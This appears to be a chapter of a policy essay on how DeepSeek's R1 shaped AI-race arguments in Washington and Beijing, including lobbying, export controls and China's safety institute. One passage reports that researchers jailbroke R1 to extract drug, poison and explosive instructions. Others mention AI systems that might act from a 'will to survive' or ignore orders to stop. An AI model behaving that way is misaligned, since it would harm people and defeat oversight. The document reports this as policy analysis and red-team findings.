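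Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the lead would be used for safety. Aschenbrenner's plan works only if the government considers safety important, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration. The plan also requires China not to start a preventive war as the United States pulls ahead. I don't think Amodei's silence shows indifference, since he called for a slowdown himself in September 2026, but a legislator who read only his DeepSeek essay would have concluded that the danger was China.

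### OpenAI's requests

On March 13, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the AI Action Plan, a policy statement the administration was then preparing. In a covering letter, OpenAI (2025) wrote that R1 was noteworthy "not because of its capabilities" but as "a gauge of the state of this competition", and that DeepSeek showed the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China, with at least one in every policy proposal.

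| OpenAI's request | Connection to China |
|---|---|
| relief from state AI laws | states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones |
| easier chip exports to friendly countries, strict controls on China | Beijing will press other countries to adopt systems like DeepSeek's |
| freedom to train on copyrighted works | Chinese developers will use the same works anyway |
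| help with finance, permits and power lines | investors' money will otherwise go to Chinese-backed projects |
| faster government purchasing of AI | China has ambitious targets for AI in its administration and military |

DeepSeek's success has little to do with several of these requests, most clearly the one about copyright. OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked while Americans lost fair use, the legal doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, "the race for AI is effectively over". But R1 learned to reason by practicing on problems with checkable answers, and V3's savings came mostly from engineering. Neither suggests that DeepSeek succeeded by using books and articles that its American rivals could not. OpenAI's claim depends on what licenses would cost and how courts would rule, and DeepSeek's models don't settle either question.

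The request about state laws matters most for loss of control. OpenAI complained of 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year. It proposed that companies joining a voluntary federal program be protected from state rules on "frontier model security". Its example of such rules was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release. The federal program, perhaps run by a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute, would work with companies on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and check foreign models for backdoors. OpenAI did not list loss of control among these dangers, and testing would become voluntary.

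OpenAI had a point about enforcement, since California can fine a company in San Francisco far more easily than one in Hangzhou. But this is at least as good an argument for a federal law as for no law. OpenAI also gave no estimate of how long safety tests would take, so it didn't show that they would make America lose the race.

Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* noted that OpenAI and Meta both used DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for before the company was widely known. OpenAI largely confirmed this when it wrote that its proposals came from, or updated, its existing "Economic Blueprint". In January, David Sacks had similarly used R1 to defend a repeal that had already happened.

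OpenAI and Anthropic described DeepSeek differently. OpenAI called it "state-controlled" and "state-subsidized", but the only specific support it offered was that Chinese law requires the company to hand over user data. Amodei described "smart, curious researchers" who were beholden to an authoritarian government. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observe in *Against racing to AGI* that both Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, say a more democratic world depends on democracies building artificial general intelligence first.

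### The investors' version

Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, took the argument further than OpenAI did. In *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, published on January 31, 2025, Alex Rampell, an investor at the firm, wrote that R1 had "confirmed how counterproductive" Biden's AI policy was. He argued that Biden had tried to limit computing power and bar open-source models for fear that China would copy them, but had only limited America's lead. Rampell said a Chinese company had now released an open model that every American company wanted to use or copy, and that America should respond with open development and "low regulatory burdens".

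Rampell misdescribed the policy. Biden's order had reporting rules for the largest models, but it did not cap computing power or ban open models.

His own figures also weaken his argument. He wrote that the number of start-ups founded in China each year fell from 51,302 in 2018 to about 260 in 2024, and blamed "regulatory overreach" and an increasingly restrictive business climate. If so, DeepSeek built R1 in a country where regulation had helped cut the number of new start-ups each year by 99 percent, and R1 still nearly matched the best American model. Regulation may affect how many companies a country gets, but DeepSeek's success is not evidence that light regulation produces good models.

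Rampell called AI models "black boxes", flexible but unpredictable, whose behavior nobody can fully explain. That is one of the facts behind worries about loss of control, but Rampell worried that an adversary could exploit it to distort the truth. He did not consider that a model's own makers might fail to understand or control it.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the general argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and breaks it into three assumptions: that a lead will last, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that moving faster without rules makes a country safer. R1 casts doubt on the first. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months, and if rivals catch up that quickly, a country gains very little by dropping a safety rule. Amodei can reply that a shortage of chips would make the lead last,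 but Rampell can't easily say the same, because an open model gives the results to everyone, including China. Abiri's case against the second assumption is weaker because, as he acknowledges, much of the research on whether rules hold back innovation concerns environmental regulation, and AI may be different.

### The safety researchers' reply

An AI summit of governments and companies in Paris on February 10 and 11 gave researchers who feared loss of control an occasion to respond to DeepSeek. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, had just led the first *International AI Safety Report*. Presenting it in Paris on February 6, he said that DeepSeek had "sped up the race, which isn't good for safety", according to The Sun's *International report warns against loss of control over AI*. He feared that in the longer term people could lose control of AI systems motivated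 by "their own will to survive".

Bengio had explained the connection a day earlier, complaining that companies and governments were putting their effort into winning instead of making sure not to build "something that blows up in our face" (Clarke, 2025, *AI arms race 'risks amplifying the existential dangers of superintelligence'*). He added in another interview, VinFuture Prize's *'AI godfather' sounds the alarm on growing risks in the AI race*, that cheap, powerful models also make misuse easier.

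Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was in Paris that week too, for a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which he helps direct. He wanted "cast-iron guarantees" that AI systems would not cause mass harm, according to AFP's *AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'*. One speaker at the conference called a race between China and the United States to artificial general intelligence (AGI) a "suicide race", according to notes by Knott, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington. The speaker thought that because neither country knew how to control AGI, each had a selfish reason to regulate it at home.

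Rendall and colleagues explain the reasoning behind such warnings in more detail. A powerful system is faster and easier to build if its developer doesn't make it safe. If each side believes that coming first is worth almost anything, it will move people and money from safety to speed, keep its work secret, and avoid sharing safety research with the other. The least careful developer may then get there first, and even a careful one may prefer a serious chance of disaster to certain defeat.

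These were predictions. To show that DeepSeek itself made AI less safe, Bengio would need cases in which a company skipped a test or released a model sooner because of R1. The effect would also be limited, because a company that would have done little safety work anyway has little to cut, and companies were already competing hard with domestic rivals.

Bengio and Aschenbrenner both assume that a closer race leaves less room for caution. Aschenbrenner wants to regain that room by getting further ahead, while Bengio wants governments to oversee those competing. The United States can try to get further ahead on its own, but doing so gives China a reason to hurry. Oversight avoids that problem but works best if both countries adopt it. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI work, said that rules for AI work only when most nations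 agree to them, and that cooperation seemed to be declining.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment was more hopeful. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), he saw the coming Paris summit as a chance for American and Chinese companies to agree on safety measures. A narrower capability gap makes such an agreement more valuable, since promises from American companies alone would cover less of the frontier. But at the summit, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a communiqué that critics had faulted for lacking enforceable commitments.

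### Where the race story came from

Some critics thought the safety researchers conceded too much by accepting that there was a race. The Transformer article draws on a paper its writer co-wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, and two others. The article dates American fears of losing to China to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

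Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024, a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". On January 21, 2025, six days before Nvidia's fall, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

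Legislators had adopted the idea too. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of congressional hearings in 2023 and 2024, identifies "AI nationalism" as a common theme. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, suggested that AI built on American values could help stop the spread of the "Chinese system". DeepSeek made warnings about losing an AI race to China more believable, because China no longer seemed to be years behind.

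Ó hÉigeartaigh's strongest claim, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, is that the idea of China racing the United States to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Many of those actors stood to gain contracts, investment or lighter regulation.

But Transformer's history shows that not all of them had something to sell. Jason Matheny, one of the people behind the first chip controls, had researched existential risk at Oxford. Two of the think tanks that shaped Biden's policy received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes and, as the article discloses, Transformer's main funder. Wang later coauthored a paper warning that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. So people can frame AI as a race and also worry about losing control of it, even if they talk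 only about China in public.

### What Chinese founders say they want

The critics also argue that Americans misread China's aims. According to Transformer, Beijing's AI+ initiative, a policy of spreading AI through industry, public services and government, does not mention artificial general intelligence. The Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool computing power, which a state program to build such a system would need to do. The usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds more like a useful tool than a decisive weapon.

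The best reply is that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing artificial general intelligence, as Transformer acknowledges. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive calls it the company's primary objective. The critics answer that these companies have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will produce general intelligence, and think that an AI needs a body to learn from the physical world.

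DeepSeek's success makes this answer less convincing. The company had just matched o1 with far less money than its American rivals and without any national program to build artificial general intelligence, so Beijing's plans are a poor guide to what Chinese companies can do. But the founders' ambitions do not show that the Chinese state wants to use the technology to achieve global dominance, which is the American claim. I think the critics are mostly right about the government in early 2025 and only partly right about the companies.

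Whether Beijing is racing matters less for loss of control than for foreign policy. If it isn't, Washington has less reason to cut corners, but companies in both countries could still build AI systems they can't control.

Repeating the race story could also help make it true. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House released its Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant there said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's complaint, reported secondhand, but it suggests that when Americans describe AI as a race, they could reduce concern about loss of control in China as well as in the United States.

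## How Beijing received DeepSeek's success

China's leaders had noticed DeepSeek before most politicians in Washington had heard of it. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, released R1 at around noon on January 20, 2025, and then left for Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing. Premier Li Qiang was holding a symposium there on his annual government work report. The guests included bankers, a robotics expert and a world champion gymnast, and only Liang came from a company that builds large language models.

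### Liang's two meetings

The premier's staff must have invited Liang before they could know how the world would react to R1, so they were more likely responding to V3 or DeepSeek's earlier work. He was an unusual choice. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile, noted that he had given only two interviews, both to the Chinese outlet Waves. The head of MiniMax, another AI start-up, was only the second guest from an AI company when he attended the premier's symposium a year later, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan*.

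Liang became famous within days. Over the Lunar New Year holiday, crowds visited the village in Guangdong province where he grew up, and banners there welcomed him home, according to Defense One's *To China, DeepSeek is more than an app*.

On February 17, Liang attended President Xi Jinping's meeting with the heads of private companies. Six executives spoke, including the founder of Huawei and the chairmen of the carmaker BYD and the agricultural company New Hope, and Liang was one of several prominent guests who listened, according to Fortune (2025). The main state outlets named only some of those present. The Standard's *DeepSeek founder confirmed in the meeting with Xi* reported that a social media account run by the state broadcaster's parent company had confirmed Liang's attendance. State television showed Xi shaking his hand, according to the China newsletter Sinocism.

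Analysts read the meeting as a symbolic end to Beijing's crackdown on technology companies, which had in practice wound down years before. Xi was reassuring private companies in general, since carmakers and a farm business also attended. But he included DeepSeek's founder, whom few people had known two months earlier, alongside the founders of China's largest businesses.

### The "technology blockade"

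Xinhua, the state news agency, began celebrating before Nvidia's shares fell. On January 25, *China's AI advances thwart U.S. suppression policy* (Chen, Guo et al., 2025) reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos that R1 and other Chinese models had frustrated American attempts to hold the country back. One of the experts it quoted was Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who has warned for years that people could lose control of advanced AI. His quotes covered only how quickly China had caught up and how foolish it was to damage scientific cooperation for geopolitical reasons.

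A week later, an explainer from Xinhua (2025) praised DeepSeek's low costs and open-source approach, mostly in the words of Americans and executives at American companies. It called V3's $5.57 million the model's "manufacturing cost" and compared it with the hundreds of millions that American companies spend, a mistake many Americans also made that week. Neither Xinhua article mentions any danger from AI itself. The articles show what the state wanted the public to admire, but the omission is weak evidence of what officials thought in private, because short news items about a successful product rarely discuss such dangers.

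The tone became more triumphant in February. Liu and Widder compared official and public language about DeepSeek in both countries. They quote a Xinhua article that called R1 an "arrival out of nowhere" and described China as leading and the United States as following. Another described Chinese companies breaking through a "technology blockade". A third, in March, accused Washington of trying to strangle Chinese industry and argued that sanctions only force Chinese companies to innovate.

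Senior officials made the same argument. In March, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters that "where there is blockade, there is breakthrough," as quoted by GZERO Media, an American outlet on world politics. *DeepSeek proves 'small yard, high fence' cannot hinder innovation*, an editorial in the nationalist Party newspaper Global Times, placed the company in a line of Chinese successes under American pressure that included Huawei. "Small yard, high fence" was the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a small number of technologies.

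As Defense One pointed out, Chinese state media did not mention that DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia's H800 chips. R1 showed that Chinese engineers could do excellent work with somewhat restricted hardware, but Beijing presented it as proof that they didn't need American hardware.

These Chinese accounts framed the race differently from Washington. Schumer and the House Select Committee feared that China would reach artificial general intelligence first. In the Chinese accounts, the main danger was that a stronger country would cut China off from technology it needed, and DeepSeek was good news because it made that seem less likely. Chinese state media came to reject the Sputnik comparison. People's Daily's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) called it a product of Cold War thinking that justifies confrontation between blocs. Xinhua's boast about leading while America followed suggests that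 the objection was partly to being likened to the Soviet Union.

### What defense analysts saw in it

Chinese policy and defense analysts wrote mainly about strategic autonomy, a country's ability to develop important technology without depending on a rival. Defense One reported that Pan Helin, an expert with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, praised DeepSeek for showing that China could follow its own course without relying on American chip suppliers.

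Xu Bingjun, a researcher at the Huayu think tank in Beijing and the state-affiliated Liaowang Institute, thought DeepSeek's low costs made its work a "paradigm shift in military AI". If the armed forces could train advanced systems on consumer-grade hardware, he argued, many more units and suppliers could afford them, and American controls on the best chips would matter less. He expected the models to process battlefield data in real time, reduce human error, strengthen defenses against cyberattacks and make autonomous weapons more effective. Other military analysts also expected uses in war games and unmanned ships.

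Defense One wrote that these writers might be overstating DeepSeek's importance, because its models were still weaker than the best American ones and China could run short of chips. A chatbot that is good at mathematics is also far from being a system that commanders can trust in battle. R1 had also done much worse than o1 on a test of factual recall. None of the analysts quoted in the article considered that an autonomous system might do something its commanders did not intend. Xu counted fewer human errors as a benefit, but people who are removed from a decision cannot catch the machine's errors.

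### The rush to deploy

Chinese state bodies had been slow to adopt language models because the best ones were foreign or closed, according to Trivium China's *Chinese state institutions rapidly adopt DeepSeek* (2025). R1 was Chinese and open, so an office could run it on its own servers, keeping its documents in-house and paying only for the computing.

Shenzhen was the first to adopt DeepSeek's models, with its Longgang district installing R1 in early February for more than 20,000 civil servants. Neighboring Futian introduced 70 "AI employees" on February 18, according to China Daily. China Daily also reported that the three state telecom operators put DeepSeek's models on their cloud services and that state energy companies followed. The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (2025) reports that authorities urged local officials in February to use DeepSeek in making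 decisions, the first time they had recommended a specific model for this purpose.

By early March, 72 provincial and city governments had deployed DeepSeek, according to a Chinese think tank cited in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025). Most of the uses Thome describes are modest. Beijing's "AI civil servant" helps businesses register and fill in forms. Guiyang went further and used the model in its emergency dispatch system, where it can recommend first aid. Shenzhen told residents that it had tested the model thoroughly and that human staff would remain available around the clock. Thome took these assurances as a sign that people were still suspicious of AI.

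She also thought a shortage of usable computing power would slow the rollout. China had announced more than 500 data centers in two years and finished at least 150 by the end of 2024, but many stood idle. Their builders included a textile manufacturer and an MSG producer.

Local officials rushed to adopt DeepSeek partly because they compete for investment and for their superiors' approval. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Singer and Sheehan 2025), compares the rush with the one that followed Beijing's national AI plan of 2017. The number of local governments using DeepSeek is therefore a better measure of political enthusiasm than of how useful they found it.

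### The AI+ targets

Beijing announced the AI+ initiative in 2024, before R1 existed. For the first year or so, the leadership used it to tell officials and companies what it wanted, without giving ministries particular jobs. Singer and Sheehan call this a "policy meme". Provinces set their own goals. Liaoning, in the northeastern industrial belt, aimed for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) by 2027.

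China's State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (August 2025) covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and international cooperation. It calls for the "penetration rate" of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and for China to become an "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035.

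These figures are less dramatic than they look, because the State Council did not define the penetration rate and counts phones, cars, household appliances and wearables as smart devices. If people replace their phones as usual, much of the target could be met without anyone letting a machine make an important decision. The goal for agents is harder to meet.

DeepSeek probably did more to make the plan credible than to change its direction. Few provinces could have afforded to train a first-rate model, but they could adapt R1 or one of Alibaba's open Qwen models cheaply. The State Council also promised support for open-source projects, including course credit for students who contribute to them.

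Private investors were much less excited. Venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier, which Singer and Sheehan attribute to slow growth, regulatory scrutiny and geopolitical uncertainty. Deals take months to arrange, so many of those investors had probably decided before R1 was released. Still, private investment did not surge, and heavily indebted local governments and state companies did much of the early spending.

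### Guarding a national treasure

While state media praised DeepSeek for sharing its work with the world, the company and the authorities were restricting its staff's travel and outside contacts. In March 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* reported that executives had restricted some researchers' travel abroad. The provincial government of Zhejiang, where DeepSeek's parent company is based, had begun screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders. Officials also told headhunters to stop approaching DeepSeek's employees, according to Singer and Sheehan.

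Some DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* noted that it was unclear whether the order came from the company or the government. The stated worry was that employees knew information that could count as state secrets. All of these accounts rest on unnamed sources, though several outlets later reported similar restrictions at other companies.

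DeepSeek had already published R1's parameters and a detailed account of its training, so a travel ban could protect only the company's unpublished work. The ban could also keep the people who did that work from taking jobs in California.

### Carnegie's model of confidence and control

Singer and Sheehan attribute this mixture of celebration and restriction to Chinese leaders' desire for both economic growth and political control. In their account, the balance depends on how leaders think China is doing. Leaders loosen the rules when they believe the country is behind in technology, so that companies can catch up, and tighten control when they feel strong, because they think the industry can withstand it. Tightening is also easier when the economy is healthy than when it is weak.

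They divide Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods.

| Period | View of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go Era", 2017 to early 2020 | behind but catching up | growth of about 6.5% a year | heavy investment, few rules |
| "Crackdown Era", 2020 to late 2022 | level with America, or ahead in places | growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | action against big technology companies, rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
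| "Catch-Up Era", late 2022 to early 2025 | behind again after ChatGPT | growth of 3.1% in 2022, high youth unemployment | softer rules, more say for economic planners |
| "Crossroads Era", from early 2025 | back at the frontier | weak growth, scarce private funding | unsettled when they wrote in July 2025 |

The second and third periods fit the model best. During the crackdown, Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the Party believed that China had caught up. Regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and required recommendation algorithms to promote "positive energy".

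ChatGPT then showed that China had fallen behind in language models, just as its economic growth slumped. In April 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, proposed that companies guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output, which no developer could do. Scholars and companies such as Baidu objected, and the final rules in July were much milder. A leading legal scholar used a phrase popular in Party circles, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," as the title of her analysis.

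R1 upset the pattern by restoring the leadership's confidence while the economy remained weak. Singer and Sheehan argue that confidence and the economy had previously risen and fallen together, which made the choice between control and restraint fairly obvious. Now Beijing had reason to tighten control because it was confident, but also reason to hold back because the economy was weak, so they expected its next moves to be unusually hard to predict. They saw early signs of tightening in the restrictions on DeepSeek and in rules adopted in March 2025 that require companies to label AI-generated content. The government was also planning digital IDs that would give it more data about internet users and leave companies with less.

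Singer and Sheehan's figures suggest that leaders' confidence in Chinese AI and the strength of the economy had diverged before. From 2017 to 2019, leaders thought China was behind in AI while the economy grew at a healthy 6.5 percent, and policy was loose. The crackdown began in 2020, when growth dropped to 2.3 percent. In both cases, Beijing's policy matched its view of Chinese technology better than the state of the economy. If that pattern held after DeepSeek, policy was more likely to tighten. However, four periods are very few to generalize from, and Singer and Sheehan chose the boundaries between them in hindsight.

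### What Beijing did next

Since the paper appeared, Beijing has reportedly moved mostly toward more control. In April 2026, officials told leading AI companies, including Moonshot and ByteDance, to refuse American money unless they had clearance, and by May the travel restrictions had spread from DeepSeek to other private companies, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. By September, spouses and children of some executives needed permission to go abroad, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). The internet regulator was also investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' requests to Anthropic's Claude, according to the same article.

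The state planning agency also ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. Over the following months, the commerce ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's best models, according to Reuters sources cited in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

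On October 16, the government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of exports that are banned or need permission. A large model would qualify if it met any of three tests, according to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*:

- more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training
- more than 2 trillion parameters
- performance among the top ten in the world

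The first threshold is about 33 times the computing power DeepSeek used for V3, and the second is three times V3's size. R1 would have come under the rules only through the third test, which it might well have met in January 2025. The proposal would also ban exports of models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of agents built mainly for defense, core government work or critical infrastructure.

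In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Chinese experts explained the list by saying that China used to depend on importing technology but now exports it as well, so it has more to protect. Their explanation is close to Singer and Sheehan's theory.

Fear is just as good an explanation for some of these measures. The Straits Times reported that Chinese officials were deeply worried in mid-2026 that Washington might use Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws, against China. In June the American government had ordered Anthropic to keep its most advanced models from foreigners. Under the Carnegie model, officials who feel behind should loosen control, but these officials felt behind in at least one important respect and tightened it.

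Beijing also changed the kind of control it used. In the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, it restrained companies at home and regulated what they showed the public. Its main measures in 2026 stop people, money and technology from leaving the country, while AI+ pushes companies and local governments to use AI as widely as possible. Beijing loosened and tightened at once, so a single scale from loose to tight doesn't describe this policy well.

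The export rules also leave a lot of room for business. According to Stan, companies can still offer listed models abroad through apps, websites and paid connections to their servers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also noted the exemption for server access. Within a week of the announcement, an account linked to the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could release open models and license them overseas. This looks like the economic restraint that Singer and Sheehan thought possible. But almost any mixture of control and restraint would fit a theory that predicts tighter control softened by economic worries, so the rules are only limited evidence for it.

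DeepSeek, at least, had meanwhile found it easier to raise money. Its first outside fundraising set a record for a Chinese technology start-up, and its investors included Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a state AI investment fund, according to Fortune (2026). In October it reportedly raised $15 billion. The company now has more money for research, but it is less free to ignore Beijing because the state is one of its owners.

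### Control over companies and control over AI

In Carnegie's model, control means the Party's power over companies, data and what people read. A government can have much of that power and still be unable to correct or stop an AI system. A system that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen massacre would satisfy censors, but it would still be dangerous if it pursued goals its makers never intended.

Chinese regulators' checks focus on politics. Teams from the Cyberspace Administration audit whether chatbots respond acceptably to sensitive questions. The agency registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. The political bias that models learn in training can be hard to remove. Some foreign companies that adapted a DeepSeek model tried to remove its pro-Party bias and failed, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute.

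Safeguards against dangerous requests were much weaker. Researchers at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, got R1 to give accurate instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives in about five minutes. They used a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier and that OpenAI had long since blocked. They concluded that Beijing puts national standing ahead of safety. Their test shows that strict political supervision had not produced careful engineering in general. It covers only misuse, in which the model obeys a person with bad intentions, so it can't show how the model would behave if its own goals went wrong.

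Beijing's political control over AI companies may still help it deal later with the risk of losing control of AI. Its registry of recommendation algorithms became the basis for its registry of generative AI, and officials learned from running the first registry what they could usefully ask of companies. A state that can stop a company's researchers from traveling and vet its investors could also order it to delay a dangerous model. According to The Straits Times, Chinese legal experts at a roundtable in May 2026 proposed keeping the most sensitive frontier models from public release. This would prevent a future model like R1 from being released in a form that cannot be recalled.

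Beijing built its strongest controls around DeepSeek to keep the technology Chinese. Its export proposal uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to identify models too valuable to leave the country without permission. Biden's revoked order used the same threshold to determine which companies had to report safety tests to the government. The Chinese leadership also addressed the dangers of AI itself in 2025. Xi warned of unprecedented risks at a Politburo session in April, and China launched CnAISDA, its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

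## Loss of control in Chinese policy after DeepSeek

On December 24, 2024, four weeks before it released R1, DeepSeek signed a pledge on the safety of its models, along with sixteen other Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. The China AI Industry Alliance, which is guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, had launched the pledge, titled *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) in English.

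### The companies' promises

The signatories agreed to set up safety teams, have experts attack their models before release to find weaknesses (red-teaming), protect data and infrastructure, and tell the public about their models' limits. Loss of control comes up only in the last of the six commitments, in which the companies promise to research "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, along with bias and discrimination, and to share what they find. The commitments would still allow a company to sell an agent that it found had ignored orders to stop, as long as it published the finding.

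An earlier international pledge asked for more. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic promised to define red lines for dangerous capabilities and to say what they would do if a model crossed one. Singer found the wording of the two documents so similar that he thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, but the Chinese version has no red lines. He suggests that Beijing wanted to look welcoming to AI after its crackdown on technology companies. Red lines might not have changed much in practice. Three Chinese start-ups, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, also signed the Seoul pledge, and none of them had fulfilled it by the autumn of 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

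The Chinese commitments carry no penalties, but the government did follow up on them. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that CAICT, a think tank under the ministry, asked the companies to describe their safety teams and test data by March 15, 2025, and pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies as models. Its publisher, Concordia AI, is a Beijing organization that researches and promotes AI safety, so it has some interest in showing that the subject is gaining ground. Singer adds that recommendations the same alliance made in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

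The alliance's members repeated the commitments in July 2025, adding slightly more about frontier risks. AI Frontiers called DeepSeek "conspicuously absent" from the second round. Its absence is weak evidence that the company had lost interest, since the additions were small and its first signature still applied.

### CnAISDA and the Paris summit

On January 21, 2025, the day after R1 came out, Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven top leaders, spoke about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He called unchecked competition over AI a "gray rhino", a Chinese policy term for a likely danger that people neglect, and said China would not take part in reckless competition. Concordia AI notes that officials seldom use the term for a specific risk, and that in finance its use has tended to accompany government action. Ding's staff had almost certainly written the speech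 before they knew how R1 would affect the markets, so it shows what the leadership was prepared to say about AI risk independently of DeepSeek.

Three weeks later, China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing to the Paris AI summit as Xi's special representative. It had sent only a vice minister to the 2023 summit at Bletchley. China signed the Paris communiqué, which was mostly about developing AI. The United States refused to sign, and Vice President JD Vance played down safety in his speech.

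At a side event in Paris, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, as their country's answer to the foreign AI safety institutes. It has eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
- three state-backed labs, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
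- two government-affiliated think tanks, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) give the most thorough account of CnAISDA in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie paper based on dozens of interviews. They found that it mainly represents China in talks with other countries' institutes and advises the government. It does not test models. Britain's institute started with about £50 million a year and has more than 100 staff, while CnAISDA seemed to have no staff or budget of its own. Its address and phone number are at Tsinghua, and its website is only in English.

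CnAISDA's standing comes mostly from three people at Tsinghua. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, acts as CnAISDA's public voice, although she does not appear on its website. She wrote that it was "established with government support". Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor. He told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, a policy scholar who advises the State Council, introduced CnAISDA in Paris. He had chaired the committee behind a 2021 set of ethical norms, which included keeping AI under human control.

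Fu also used the launch to defend open-weight models against Yoshua Bengio, who fears that releasing ever more powerful ones could lead to catastrophe. She conceded that they may be easier to misuse but argued that openness helps people find problems. Finding a problem, however, doesn't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

### Why the government backed it

Singer and colleagues think the government supported CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in international discussions of frontier AI. They add that Chinese leaders had signaled some concern about safety but put economic growth first. CnAISDA represents China abroad but does no testing at home, so it gives the government a place among the safety institutes without slowing Chinese companies down. Its name also changes with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

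Their account of what CnAISDA does is convincing. CnAISDA's weakness is publicly documented, but it could have more than one cause. In 2024, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai were competing to become China's safety institute, and a loose network let the government avoid choosing among them. Rivalry among its institutions could have led to the same arrangement even if the leadership cared about loss of control.

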